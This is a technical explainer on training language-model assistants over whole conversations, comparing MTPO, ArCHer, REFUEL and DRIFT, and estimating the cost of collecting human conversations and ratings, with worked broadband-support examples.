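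The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which Gemini Ultra preferred the multi-turn method. Multi-turn RLHF uses the same kind of optimization but fits a fixed reward model to the preferences between whole conversations. MTPO-τ is a version of MTPO that plays against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy.

| Method and model size | Against imitation only | Against single-turn RLHF | Against multi-turn RLHF |
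|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF, 770 million parameters | 83.6 | 54.8 | – |
| MTPO-τ, 770 million | 91.4 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| Multi-turn RLHF, 3 billion | 89.9 | 82.0 | – |
| MTPO-τ, 3 billion | 95.9 | 93–95 | 86.1 |

(The paper gives 95.1% for one comparison and 6.9% for the same comparison the other way round, which don't add up to 100, hence the range.)

These margins are big, but they measure agreement with Gemini, which also supplied the training preferences. No people took part. The judge's instructions also define a good lesson by things "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity, enthusiasm and active participation, so a teacher could win most of these comparisons without the student learning more.

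In the single-turn RLHF baseline, a judge normally predicts which of two replies will lead to a better lesson. In a second version, the researchers continued the lesson from each reply to its end and had the judge compare the endings. With a smaller judge, Flan-T5, this second version won only 48.5% of comparisons against the first, even though seeing the endings removed the guesswork.

Shani and colleagues suggest that such an estimate is right for the policy that produced the endings but becomes biased as training changes the policy. If so, knowing how a conversation ended is of limited use unless someone keeps collecting new endings. This reason for collecting fresh data doesn't depend on covariate shift in the histories. It is still a conjecture, because no version of the experiment refreshes only the endings.

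With the same smaller judge, multi-turn RLHF and MTPO each won about 60% of comparisons against the best single-turn methods. The spread between runs was 5 to 6 points for multi-turn RLHF and smaller for MTPO.

In the second experiment, Car Dealer, a model tries to sell a car for the highest price. The price is a true reward, so the researchers could check how much using only preferences lowers MTPO's score. When each method's feedback came directly from the true price, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 58.4 and MTPO 57.1. When each method's feedback came from a model trained on preference data, RLHF scored 53.2 and MTPO 58.6. The 95% intervals are all ±0.3 or less.

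So MTPO lost little or nothing by using preferences. But it did better with a learned imitation of the feedback than with the feedback itself, which is hard to explain. Differences of about a point probably depend on details of the training set-up, and only RLHF's drop to 53.2 looks large enough to be good evidence about the methods.

MTPO training ran for 50,000 steps with a batch size of 16. If each item in a batch was a fresh conversation, one training run used 800,000 conversations.

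### Learning to predict the ending

A critic is a network that predicts how a conversation will end, so the algorithm can judge each reply without waiting for the ending. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic that treats each whole reply as one step, and uses it in place of the reward model in otherwise ordinary single-turn training.

The critic consists of two networks. Q(s, a) predicts the final outcome if the assistant sends reply a after history s, and V(s) predicts it before the assistant has chosen a reply. Each learns from the other. After a reply a, an immediate reward r (usually zero until the end) and a user message that leads to the new history s′, training moves

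- Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less
- V(s) towards the average of Q(s, a) over replies that the current policy would send.

In the broadband example, with γ = 1, the assistant asks its question, the customer replies "the account one", and V gives a 0.95 chance of success from there. The target for this instance of the question is then 0.95, even if the assistant later sends a dead link and the conversation fails. When a customer leaves instead of answering, the target is 0. Since 90% answer and 10% leave, Q for the question settles at 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The dead link gets a low Q of its own, and the failure it causes no longer lowers the question's target.

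The policy then learns from the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s). If the policy asks half the time, V is 0.7275, so asking has an advantage of about +0.13 and answering at once has an advantage of about −0.13. This part of training needs no user, because the policy can write new replies to a stored history and the critic can score them. However, the critic's score for a reply unlike anything users have seen is a guess.

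ArCHer can also learn from conversations held by older versions of the policy. The critic's target for Q depends on how the user responded to a reply, and that response remains valid evidence whichever model wrote the reply. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep every conversation and train on all of them. PPO has to discard its conversations after using them, which they consider impractical when the other party is a person or a slow web server. They report that ArCHer needs about a hundredth as much interaction as on-policy methods such as PPO on their benchmark tasks, though the saving should not be expected to be the same on every task.

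The final reward also has fewer steps to pass back through when the critic evaluates replies rather than tokens. For ten replies of 100 tokens each, ArCHer's critic has ten steps and a token-level critic has 1,000. ILQL, a token-level method, took more than ten days to finish on one task in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, while imitating only the successful conversations took less than a day.

The critic's weakness is that it learns partly from its own predictions. If V is too high for some history, Q becomes too high for replies that lead there, and the policy starts to send them more often. During live training, users' responses to those replies correct the mistake. Training on a fixed dataset provides no such correction, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it often leads to severe overestimation. Zhang and colleagues cite the build-up of such errors over long conversations as their reason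 for leaving a critic out of MICA.

### Two endings from one point

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues tested on fresh and old histories, estimates the difference between two replies without a critic. It lets the conversation run to its end after each of them and compares the final scores. The derivation takes a few steps, and it starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the expected outcome without moving too far from the current policy π_t:

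maximize E[Q(s, y)] − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_t)

Here y is a reply, Q is the expected final reward if π_t carries on afterwards, and η sets how far the policy may move. The exact solution multiplies each reply's current probability by e^(ηQ):

π_(t+1)(y | s) = π_t(y | s) × e^(ηQ(s, y)) / Z(s)

This is the same form as MTPO's update without the pull towards a reference policy. Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, so the formula isn't usable as it stands. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

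Q(s, y) = (1/η) × [ln Z(s) + ln(π_(t+1)(y | s) / π_t(y | s))]

Now take a second reply y′ to the same history and subtract its equation from this one. Z(s) depends only on the history, so it cancels:

Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′) = (1/η) × [ln(π_(t+1)(y | s) / π_t(y | s)) − ln(π_(t+1)(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s))]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the language model can compute. The left-hand side contains two unknown Q-values, but their difference is easy to estimate by sampling. From history s, we send y, let the policy finish the conversation, and call the final score r. We then return to s, send y′, let the policy finish again, and call that score r′. By definition, the average of r over all possible continuations is Q(s, y), and the average of r′ is Q(s, y′), so r − r′ is an unbiased estimate of Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′).

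REFUEL puts r − r′ in place of the unknown difference and trains the new policy π to minimize

( (1/η) × [ln(π(y | s) / π_t(y | s)) − ln(π(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s))] − (r − r′) )²

Predicting the average of the target minimizes squared error, so with enough pairs, the noise in individual ones doesn't bias the policy.

In the broadband case, let y be the question and y′ the router instructions, with a score of 1 for success. Only the question succeeds in 34.2% of pairs (r − r′ = 1), only the instructions succeed in 8.7% (−1), and the other 57.1% are ties (0). The average difference is 0.255, which matches the true difference between the success rates of 85.5% and 60%. In an earlier example, raters reversed this result by breaking ties in favour of the direct answer, but here a tie counts as zero. A single pair is still poor evidence, because the difference in scores has a standard deviation of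 about 0.6.

Both continuations must start from the same history for this to work. If y came from a conversation with a cheerful customer and y′ from one with a furious customer, r − r′ would mix the effects of the reply and the customer's mood, and Z(s) wouldn't cancel.

Suppose the two endings score 0.8 and 0.3, and η = 1. The loss reaches zero when one update raises the log odds of the better reply against the worse one by 0.5, which multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the two replies were equally likely before, the policy would now send the better one about 62 times for every 38 times it sends the other. A real training step moves the odds only part of the way, because the same weights have to fit thousands of other pairs.

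The right η depends on the scale of the rewards. Gao and colleagues set η to 100 in their first round with a simulated user and 10 in the second. They set it to 1 in the experiment with fixed questions, which had a different reward model. At η = 100, a gap of 0.005 between two rewards has the same effect as a gap of 0.5 at η = 1.

Each round with the simulated user drew on about 64,100 dialogues. Branching from only one turn in each limits the number of replies to generate, since trying two replies at every turn of a ten-turn conversation would produce 1,024 endings. The win rates above showed modest gains, but they don't settle whether REFUEL is better than using a critic. Gao and colleagues left PPO out of the comparison because its critic, a value network, takes too much memory.

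### Why a real user cannot go back

Gao and colleagues call resets "trivially achievable" in text generation. This is true for the assistant because a language model has no memory of the conversation beyond its context, so feeding it the first three turns puts it back at turn three. It is also true for their simulated user, which is also a language model.

A customer who has followed the router instructions can't go back to the point before receiving them. The customer remembers the instructions, may be annoyed that they didn't help, and now has a restarted router. If the assistant then asks its question, the customer's reply shows how people react to a question after a failed fix, rather than to a question asked first.

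According to Zhang, the difference between paired outcomes is an unbiased measure of a step's effect if both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same policy, length, scoring and sources of chance. The state includes everything that affects what happens next, and a transcript may leave some of it out. Even in simulation, resending the text doesn't restore the state once the assistant has used tools, since it may, for example, already have issued a refund. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) handles this by saving the complete state of the system, including tools and memory, just before each user message and reloading it to start a new branch, but a real user's state can't be saved and reloaded.

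Transcripts can't always make up for this. Zhang proves that a log of histories, replies and outcomes may not even reveal whether a reply helps or harms. In the broadband setting, a human agent on the phone might hear whether a caller is patient. Suppose the agent asks the patient half which reset they mean, answers the impatient half at once, and succeeds with everybody. The transcripts look identical up to that choice. They would be the same if asking would have worked for everyone and answering at once for only half, or if the reverse were true.

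A chat model that sees only the transcript can't choose its reply based on customer traits the transcript doesn't show. If it sometimes asks a question and sometimes answers after the same message, chance decides which customers get which reply, so the two groups are comparable. With real users, this comparison requires many people to send the same message. That may happen with "How do I reset it?" but is rare by turn three, when almost every conversation history is unique. GRPO and MTPO have a milder form of this problem because they need several conversations from one starting point, and with real users those conversations have to come from different people.

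| Method | Conversations per update | Resets | Extra networks for credit | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A fresh batch | None | Value network | One score per conversation |
| GRPO | One or more groups, each from one start | To the start | None | One score per conversation |
| MTPO | Two per starting context; batch size 16 in the experiments | To the start | Value network | Which of two conversations is better |
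| ArCHer | A batch drawn from all stored conversations | None | Q and V networks | A score at the end, or along the way |
| REFUEL | Pairs of continuations; 64,100 pairs per round in the simulated-user experiment | To any turn | None | One score for each ending |

(The table leaves out the reward or preference model that scores the conversations, and frozen copies of the policy.)

REFUEL gives the cleanest comparison between two replies, but in practice it needs a simulator past the opening message. A company that learns directly from its customers gets only one ending for each conversation. PPO can use such data but needs a lot of it, so fitting a critic to the data, as ArCHer does, is probably more promising. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a critic to logged conversations, without a simulator in the training loop.

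## What does it cost to gather fresh conversations from people?

In most of the experiments so far, a language model played the user, so generating another thousand conversations took only computing time. When a person plays the user, the developer has to find that person and pay them for the time the conversation takes, and may have to pay others to judge the transcript. The developer also has to wait for the conversations to happen, and collect new ones once training has changed the policy.

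### What researchers have paid

The cheapest human judgements are labels on short texts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, to have 5,000 TikTok comments labelled for hate speech. Participants earned £9 an hour, £234 in total, and Prolific's fee added another third. With the fee, the labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents per comment, and each comment took about 19 seconds of paid time.

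Paying people to judge a conversation can cost more than paying them to hold it. For *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), ten computer science students held 1,080 dialogues and received a $10 gift card for every 15, or about 67 cents per dialogue. Annotators then earned $5 for every ten dialogues they rated. Five people rated each dialogue, so judging it cost $2.50, nearly four times as much as holding it. The repeated ratings were useful because in 30% of the dialogues only three of the five raters agreed on overall quality.

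For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid 530 people £12 an hour to compare personalised and ordinary chat models. Each person talked to four models on each of four topics, which took 52 minutes on average and produced 8,473 conversations in total. The pay works out at about £5,500, or 65 pence per conversation, before fees. The conversations were cheap because they were short, averaging just over three minutes each, including rating time.

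The two-person dialogues in *DialNav* (2025), in which a guide gave directions to a navigator, cost more. For 2,231 dialogues averaging eight minutes, the total was about $7,500. That is $3.36 per dialogue, or about $12.60 per person-hour.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues to estimate the price of a human preference sample. That project spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, which works out to $1.30 to $1.55 per sample for labour alone. The paper's own samples, which language models wrote and judged, cost one to two cents each.

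| Task | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| Labelling a short comment, including the platform's fee | $0.08 |
| Rating a finished dialogue, one rater | $0.50 |
| Holding a dialogue, students paid in gift cards | $0.67 |
| Holding and judging a three-minute conversation, before fees | £0.65 (about $0.87) |
| One preference sample, estimated | $1.30–1.55 |
| An eight-minute dialogue between two people | $3.36 |

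The most expensive item costs about 40 times as much as the cheapest. The hourly rates we can work out are between about $12 and $16, so most of the difference in cost comes from how long the work takes.

### One label or several

How much feedback a conversation yields depends on when the developer asks for it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn, which gave about four comparisons in a typical conversation. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people rated up to four replies to their opening message and two at each later turn. Their 8,011 conversations produced 68,371 ratings, or about 8.5 per conversation.

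Suppose a participant is paid $15 an hour and a conversation lasts ten minutes. The conversation then costs $2.50. If the participant compares replies four times along the way, each comparison costs about 63 cents. If they give only one score at the end, that score costs $2.50. A preference between two whole conversations costs $5 because it takes two conversations to collect, which is eight times as much as a comparison between replies.

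The cheaper labels have the usual weakness of single-reply judgements, though, because the participant chooses before seeing where either reply leads.

Choosing replies also changes the conversation. When each turn continues from the better of two attempts, the history contains fewer of the model's mistakes than it would in use, where the model sends its first attempt. So even conversations with the current model can have some covariate shift. In the part of Bai and colleagues' project that tested for harmful behaviour, workers chose the more harmful reply, so the histories contained more harmful replies than they would in use.

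Collecting many judgements doesn't necessarily solve the credit assignment problem either. Kirk and colleagues collected 67,821 judgements in their second study, about eight per conversation, but many of these were answers to different questions about the same transcript, such as how engaging it was and how personal it felt. Such answers describe the conversation more fully, but they don't show which reply made it good or bad.

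### Paying again when the policy changes

Bai and colleagues updated their reward model and policy on the latest comparisons roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time giving the new policy to the crowdworkers. This phase produced 22,000 comparisons, which at four per conversation is about 5,500 conversations, or 1,100 a week. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the earlier, fixed dataset. Bai and colleagues caution that the quality of the workers probably also improved during the project, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

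Meta did the same on a larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons from annotators in weekly batches, from dialogues that averaged 3.9 turns. At Banerjee and colleagues' lower price of $1.30, that many comparisons would cost about $1.8 million. Meta kept collecting because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model starts to write replies unlike those the reward model was trained on.

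Later batches may also be less informative. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs in which they considered one reply significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs they could barely separate. As a policy improves, more of its replies are likely to be close in quality. If 75% of people prefer the better of two replies, about 30 judgements are enough for an 80% chance of establishing which it is. If only 55% do, it takes about 780. (A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so it doesn't need this many for each pair.)

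Weekly batches were enough for these projects because, between batches, the policy trained by generating only single replies, which doesn't require people. Training on whole conversations would require someone to reply during every update, unless the method learns from completed conversations, as *Iterative Policy Optimization* does. Even then, each round needs a new batch from the latest policy, and the paper describes a test lasting days or weeks as a typical way to collect one.

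Even a narrow task can need a large batch of data. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers collected 55,000 episodes of people asking an agent to build a tower in the first of two rounds. They added the second round's data to the first instead of replacing it, which wastes less data but leaves part of the training set out of date.

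### An illustration: training on paid conversations

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer updates a policy 200 times. Each update uses 64 starting points with eight conversations from each, as GRPO might, for a total of 200 × 64 × 8 = 102,400 conversations. At ten minutes each, they would take about 17,000 hours. Paying people $15 an hour would cost $256,000.

Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for a conversation in which the participant also compares replies. The replies in Llama 2's preference data averaged 234 tokens, or roughly 175 words. At that length, reading two replies at each of four turns comes to 1,400 words and takes about six minutes, not counting the time the participant spends writing. PRISM instructed its models to keep replies under 50 words, partly to make the task easier for participants, but short replies also make the conversations less like those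 people have with a deployed assistant.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Conversations | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102,400 | 17,067 | $256,000 |
| 3 minutes per conversation | 102,400 | 5,120 | $76,800 |
| 30 minutes per conversation | 102,400 | 51,200 | $768,000 |
| $60 an hour, for specialists | 102,400 | 17,067 | $1,024,000 |
| Five raters read each transcript for 2 minutes | 102,400 | 34,133 | $512,000 |
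| 1,000 updates | 512,000 | 85,333 | $1,280,000 |
| A method that needs 1% as many conversations | 1,024 | 171 | $2,560 |

(A platform fee of one third, as in the TikTok study, would raise the base case to about $341,000.)

Doubling any of the factors doubles the pay, so the factors that vary most in practice matter most. Conversation length and hourly pay might each vary by a factor of five or ten. The number of conversations varies far more because it depends on the training method. Paying participants for the 800,000 conversations that an MTPO run may have used would cost $2 million, but reducing the number of conversations as much as ArCHer did on its benchmark tasks would make the pay almost negligible.

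Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. At the 1,100 conversations a week that Bai and colleagues collected, 102,400 conversations would take 93 weeks. At one update a week, all 200 updates would take almost four years. A developer with 100 people available at once could collect the 512 conversations for an update in six rounds, or about an hour, and finish all 200 updates in five 40-hour weeks. But the 100 people would have to be available whenever the policy was ready for new conversations, and the training hardware would sit idle while they talked.

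### Telephone systems that learned from a few hundred calls

Researchers trained dialogue systems on live callers long before large language models, and they needed surprisingly few calls. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues built NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. The system had to decide, for example, whether to ask an open or a specific question, and whether to confirm what the caller had said.

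Fifty-four AT&T employees held 311 dialogues with a version of the system that made these choices at random. Singh and colleagues used the results to estimate how callers responded to each choice and to calculate the best policy. They then tested that policy in 124 dialogues with 21 other employees. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%, but callers' opinions of the system did not change significantly.

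The p-value for the rise in completion was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Singh and colleagues calculated it by comparing the callers' averages. Treating all the dialogues as independent lowers it to about 0.03 but overstates the evidence, because six calls from one person provide less evidence than one call from each of six people. This matters for paid collection generally, because a few workers can produce most of the dialogues. In Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 crowdworkers at one stage accounted for about 80% of the data.

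*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) went further and let an untrained system learn from callers. The system gave information about restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge, and updated its policy after every call. In 24 days, 252 paid callers held 2,960 dialogues with it. After 680 dialogues, its success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on a simulated user. Conventional methods needed around 100,000 dialogues for a system of this kind. Gašić and colleagues reduced that number with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that assumes similar situations have similar values, so the system could also use each call to learn about situations similar to those in the call.

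These systems could learn from so few calls because they had little to learn. NJFun described the state of a call with seven simple features and chose between two actions in 42 kinds of situation. The Cambridge system summarised a call in four values and had 11 basic actions. Gašić, Breslin and colleagues (2013), in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, acknowledge that the early studies were limited to very low-dimensional problems. A language model has vastly more situations and replies to learn about, but it can already hold a sensible conversation before this training begins, while the Cambridge system started by choosing at random. We therefore can't infer from the early figures how many conversations a language model needs.

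Some of the small call counts also leave out data collected earlier. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a Cambridge restaurant system to a success rate above 80% with 500 calls. The system asked callers for a rating only when its reward model's prediction was uncertain, about 150 times in 850 calls. But the network that summarised each call for the reward model had already been trained on 8,565 calls from paid callers. Asking for fewer ratings also bothers callers less, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls.

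### Paid participants and people with goals of their own

The callers in these studies had set tasks, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. This let researchers check whether the system provided everything the caller was supposed to ask for. When people call with their own problems, nobody else knows exactly what would count as success.

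People paid to pursue someone else's goal tend to forget parts of it. In 2011, Gašić and colleagues compared callers' ratings with what the calls achieved.

| Policy | Tasks fully completed | Rated a success when not fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 53.8% | 57% |
| Trained on a simulated user | 63.7% | 68% |

Callers easily noticed that a call had failed when the system behaved erratically, but they often missed that something was lacking when it behaved sensibly. Their ratings therefore became less reliable as the policy improved. Su and colleagues tried training only on calls where the rating matched the record, and needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones. This check is possible only when callers are given set tasks.

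Su and colleagues point out that real users are often unwilling to prolong a conversation to give feedback. A broadband customer whose router still doesn't work will probably notice, but may leave without saying so. Paid participants, by contrast, usually have to finish the conversation to get their money. A policy trained on their conversations might therefore ask too many questions, as might one trained with simulated customers who never lose patience.

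Paid participants can also choose their own topics, as they did for Bai and colleagues, but they then have to think of something to ask. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and suspected that this had led experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations. Real customers keep asking the same few questions, and a company's assistant mostly needs to answer those correctly.

Recruiting people who have a particular problem is expensive. Suppose one person in 50 on a recruitment website currently has a broadband fault, and a screening question takes a minute at $15 an hour. Finding one suitable participant costs $12.50, five times the pay for the conversation. Recruiting from the general population is easier, but the sample can still be skewed. PRISM used samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States and ran 33 studies in other countries, but its participants were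 still disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. A company's own customers arrive with real problems and don't need to be paid, but the company has to judge success from whatever they write or do.

### An illustration: finding out whether training worked

A developer also needs people to test the trained policy. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 50% of conversations and the new one in 52%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, the number of conversations with each version is

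n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives about 9,800 per version. At $2.50 each, the test costs $49,000. As before, the inputs are invented, apart from the error rates in the last row.

| Case | Conversations per version | Pay for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | $49,000 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 | $196,000 |
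| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | $7,800 |
| 90% to 92% | 3,200 | $16,000 |
| 50% to 52%, ten conversations per person with a correlation of 0.05 | 14,200 | $71,000 |
| 50% to 52%, measured by ratings like those of the Cambridge callers | 52,400 | $262,000 |

The number of conversations needed to detect an improvement depends most on the improvement's size, because halving the size quadruples the number. This makes repeated training hard to evaluate, since each round may add only a point or two.

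Unreliable ratings have a similar effect. While the Cambridge system was learning, callers gave a good rating to 94% of completed tasks and 57% of incomplete ones. With those error rates, a 2-point rise in the real success rate increases the share of good ratings by only 0.74 points, so detecting it takes more than five times as many conversations as it would with accurate ratings.

That calculation assumes that callers make the same errors when rating both versions. If the new policy sounds more sensible, so that callers approve 68% of incomplete tasks instead of 57%, good ratings will rise from 75.5% to 81% even if the policy completes no more tasks than before. Paying for more conversations would not correct this error, and would make the developer more confident that the new policy completes more tasks.

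## Can older conversations be reused?

At the $2.50 per conversation used above, a company would pay $250,000 to collect 100,000 conversations that it may already have in its logs. Logged conversations come from people who had real problems, and training on them doesn't expose any new user to an untested model. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) argue that, for safety, a developer should test a policy before it talks to people, so the policy first has to learn from existing conversations.

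A developer can also train on the same log as often as necessary to try different rewards or settings, whereas methods that need on-policy data require new conversations for each change. Jaques and colleagues had people chat with more than 40 dialogue models over several months, then trained new models on the combined logs using several rewards they designed after the conversations had ended.

Older conversations are difficult to reuse because the new model will behave differently from the models in the logs. This causes covariate shift and means that the logs lack some of the replies the new model could give. Methods for reusing conversations either correct for the difference between the models or keep it small.

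### Reweighting old conversations

In principle, importance weighting corrects for the difference exactly. Each logged conversation counts more if the new policy would be more likely to produce it, and less if it would be less likely. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, write the new policy's expected reward as

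J(π) = average over the log of w × R, where w = P_new(conversation) / P_old(conversation)

Both probabilities include the same factors for the user's messages, because the same users answer by the same rule. Those factors cancel, which leaves

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / π_old(a₂ | s₂)] × …

A developer with both the old and new models can compute every factor without knowing how users behave. The estimate is right on average as long as the old model had some chance of sending every reply the new one might send.

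It can also be extremely noisy. In the earlier log of 1,000 broadband conversations, the old assistant asked its question in only ten. If the new assistant always asks, those ten conversations each get a weight of 100 and the other 990 get a weight of 0. The effective sample size is roughly the number of conversations divided by the average squared weight, w². Here that average is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 100 = 10.

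A conversation's weight is the product of the weights at each of its turns. If those weights are independent, their mean squares also multiply, so the effective sample size shrinks by a constant factor with each turn. The table shows the effective sample size that remains from 1,000 conversations.

| Turns | Average squared weight of 1.1 per turn | Average squared weight of 1.5 per turn |
|---|---|---|
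| 1 | 909 | 667 |
| 3 | 751 | 296 |
| 5 | 621 | 132 |
| 10 | 386 | 17 |
| 20 | 149 | 0.3 |

With an average of 1.5 per turn, only about 1/58 of the data is left after ten turns. The new model doesn't have to be very different to reach that average. If the old policy chose evenly between two replies at each turn, a new policy that chose one of them 85% of the time would average 1.5, and one that chose it 66% of the time would average 1.1.

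PPO and GRPO avoid the long product by using a separate ratio for each token and clipping it to limit the effect of large ratios. This reduces noise but no longer fully corrects for the difference in histories, so it works best when the policy has changed only slightly since the conversations took place.

Mukherjee and colleagues remove the ratios. They replace each ratio u with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u for positive u, so the result is a lower bound on the expected reward. Raising this bound is the same as ordinary imitation, except that each conversation is weighted in proportion to its score. They use this method to train models to ask clarifying questions, with simulated conversations as the logged data.

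The bound is exact only when the new and old policies are identical, and it loosens as they diverge. In the broadband case, suppose the old model asked half the time. Weighting each conversation by its score (1 for success, 0 for failure) gives a new policy that asks 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.6), or 59%, of the time. This is an improvement, but the best policy would always ask.

### Learning values from a fixed log

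Earlier work on reusing conversations mostly tried to learn a Q-function from the log and choose replies with high predicted values. Jaques and colleagues explain that this goes wrong because the Q-function's estimates are least reliable for replies that are rare in the log, and the usual update trains on the highest estimate among the possible next actions, which is often high because of an error.

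Suppose that 20 possible replies would each succeed 60% of the time, and the estimates of their success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 79%. As with ArCHer's critic, a fixed log can't correct this overestimate.

Jaques and colleagues used two remedies. They penalised the policy for moving away from a language model that already wrote plausible dialogue. They also ran the Q-network several times, with different parts randomly switched off, and used the lowest estimate. They tested the trained models in live chats with people and found significant improvements over earlier offline methods.

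Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) were even more cautious in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. Their method, ILQL, keeps a model of the behaviour in the log and uses learned values to adjust the probability of each token, rather than training a separate policy. An extra training term makes those values more conservative.

These remedies work by keeping the new model close to what the log contains, which also limits how much it can improve. If the old broadband assistant almost never asked which reset the customer meant, a model trained with a cautious offline method is unlikely to learn to ask.

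### DRIFT: one batch, weighted by outcome

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations that are only slightly old. It samples one batch of conversations from the model before training starts, weights each according to its outcome, and trains on that batch without generating any more.

The derivation starts with the usual aim of raising the reward without moving too far from the starting model, but applies it to whole conversations τ. If p_ref is the starting model's distribution over conversations and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is

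p*(τ) = p_ref(τ) × e^(R(τ)/β) / Z

This has the same form as REFUEL's solution for a single reply. Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Online reinforcement learning moves the policy towards p* by minimizing KL(p ‖ p*), where p is the policy's own distribution. That quantity is an average over conversations drawn from p, so every update needs new ones. Mu and colleagues minimize KL(p* ‖ p) instead. This is an average over p*, which stays fixed, and conversations from the starting model can stand in for draws from p* if each has the weight

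w(τ) = e^(R(τ)/β) / Z

The loss is then −w(τ) × log p(τ), which is again weighted imitation. Both versions of the KL divergence are minimized at p* if the model can represent it exactly. Otherwise their minima can differ, although the two divergences are nearly equal for distributions close to p*.

Mu and colleagues tested this on maths problems. The model gets up to five attempts and is told "Incorrect. Please think again." after each wrong one. A solution on the first attempt scores 1, and each further attempt multiplies the score by 0.9, with a penalty for repeated answers. They sampled 16 conversations for each problem and estimated Z from their average.

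With the paper's setting of β = 0.1, the weights are very uneven. If four of the 16 conversations solve the problem at once, four solve it on the second attempt and eight fail without repeating an answer, the weights are 2.92, 1.08 and 0.0001 respectively. So the method practically discards the failures and gives quick solutions more weight than slow ones. But if all 16 conversations fail, their weights still average 1 because they are normalised, and the model learns to copy wrong answers. All 16 failed on 5.8% of the problems.

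DRIFT trains only on the last reply in each conversation. The earlier replies were all wrong, and giving them the same weight as a successful last reply would make the model more likely to repeat those mistakes.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts. The unweighted version uses the same conversations as DRIFT but gives them all a weight of 1. UFO is an online method that generates new conversations throughout training.

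| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 57.9 | 32.3 | 63.8 |
| One batch, unweighted | 46.7 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| UFO, fresh conversations | 48.5 | 71.8 | 39.9 | 72.3 |
| DRIFT, one weighted batch | 49.5 | 71.5 | 41.2 | 70.1 |

DRIFT scored within about 2 points of the online method in every comparison and beat it on maths. The multiple-choice results are hard to interpret because one of the three tests, GPQA, has four options per question, so a model with five attempts could get every question right by never repeating a wrong answer. On maths, where guessing is much harder, weighting the conversations added 2.8 points for the smaller model and 5.0 for the larger one.

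DRIFT takes less computing time than UFO. UFO's training time rose steeply as Mu and colleagues allowed more attempts per problem, while DRIFT's rose only slightly and stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Fresh conversations still helped a little. When Mu and colleagues stopped training halfway, sampled a new batch from the partly trained 3B model and continued, the average over all six tests rose from 60.5% to 61.2%. Using DRIFT for the first half of training and UFO for the second half scored 2.3 points higher than using UFO alone. A batch from the starting model therefore produced most of the gain on this task, but it can only strengthen behaviour that the starting model already shows.

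### Why unpredictable users are harder

In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the "user" always sends the same message after a wrong answer. Their derivation depends on this, because p* is a distribution over whole conversations, including the user's turns. If users' messages vary, the policy can't produce p*, since it doesn't control what the user writes. Mu and colleagues leave unpredictable human feedback to future work.

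The error can be large. In the broadband case, suppose the starting model asks half the time, a success scores 1 and β is 0.1. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty would ask 93% of the time. Training with DRIFT's weights would produce a policy that asks only 59% of the time, because every successful conversation gets the same large weight, including the 60 in 100 direct-answer conversations where the answer happened to suit the customer.

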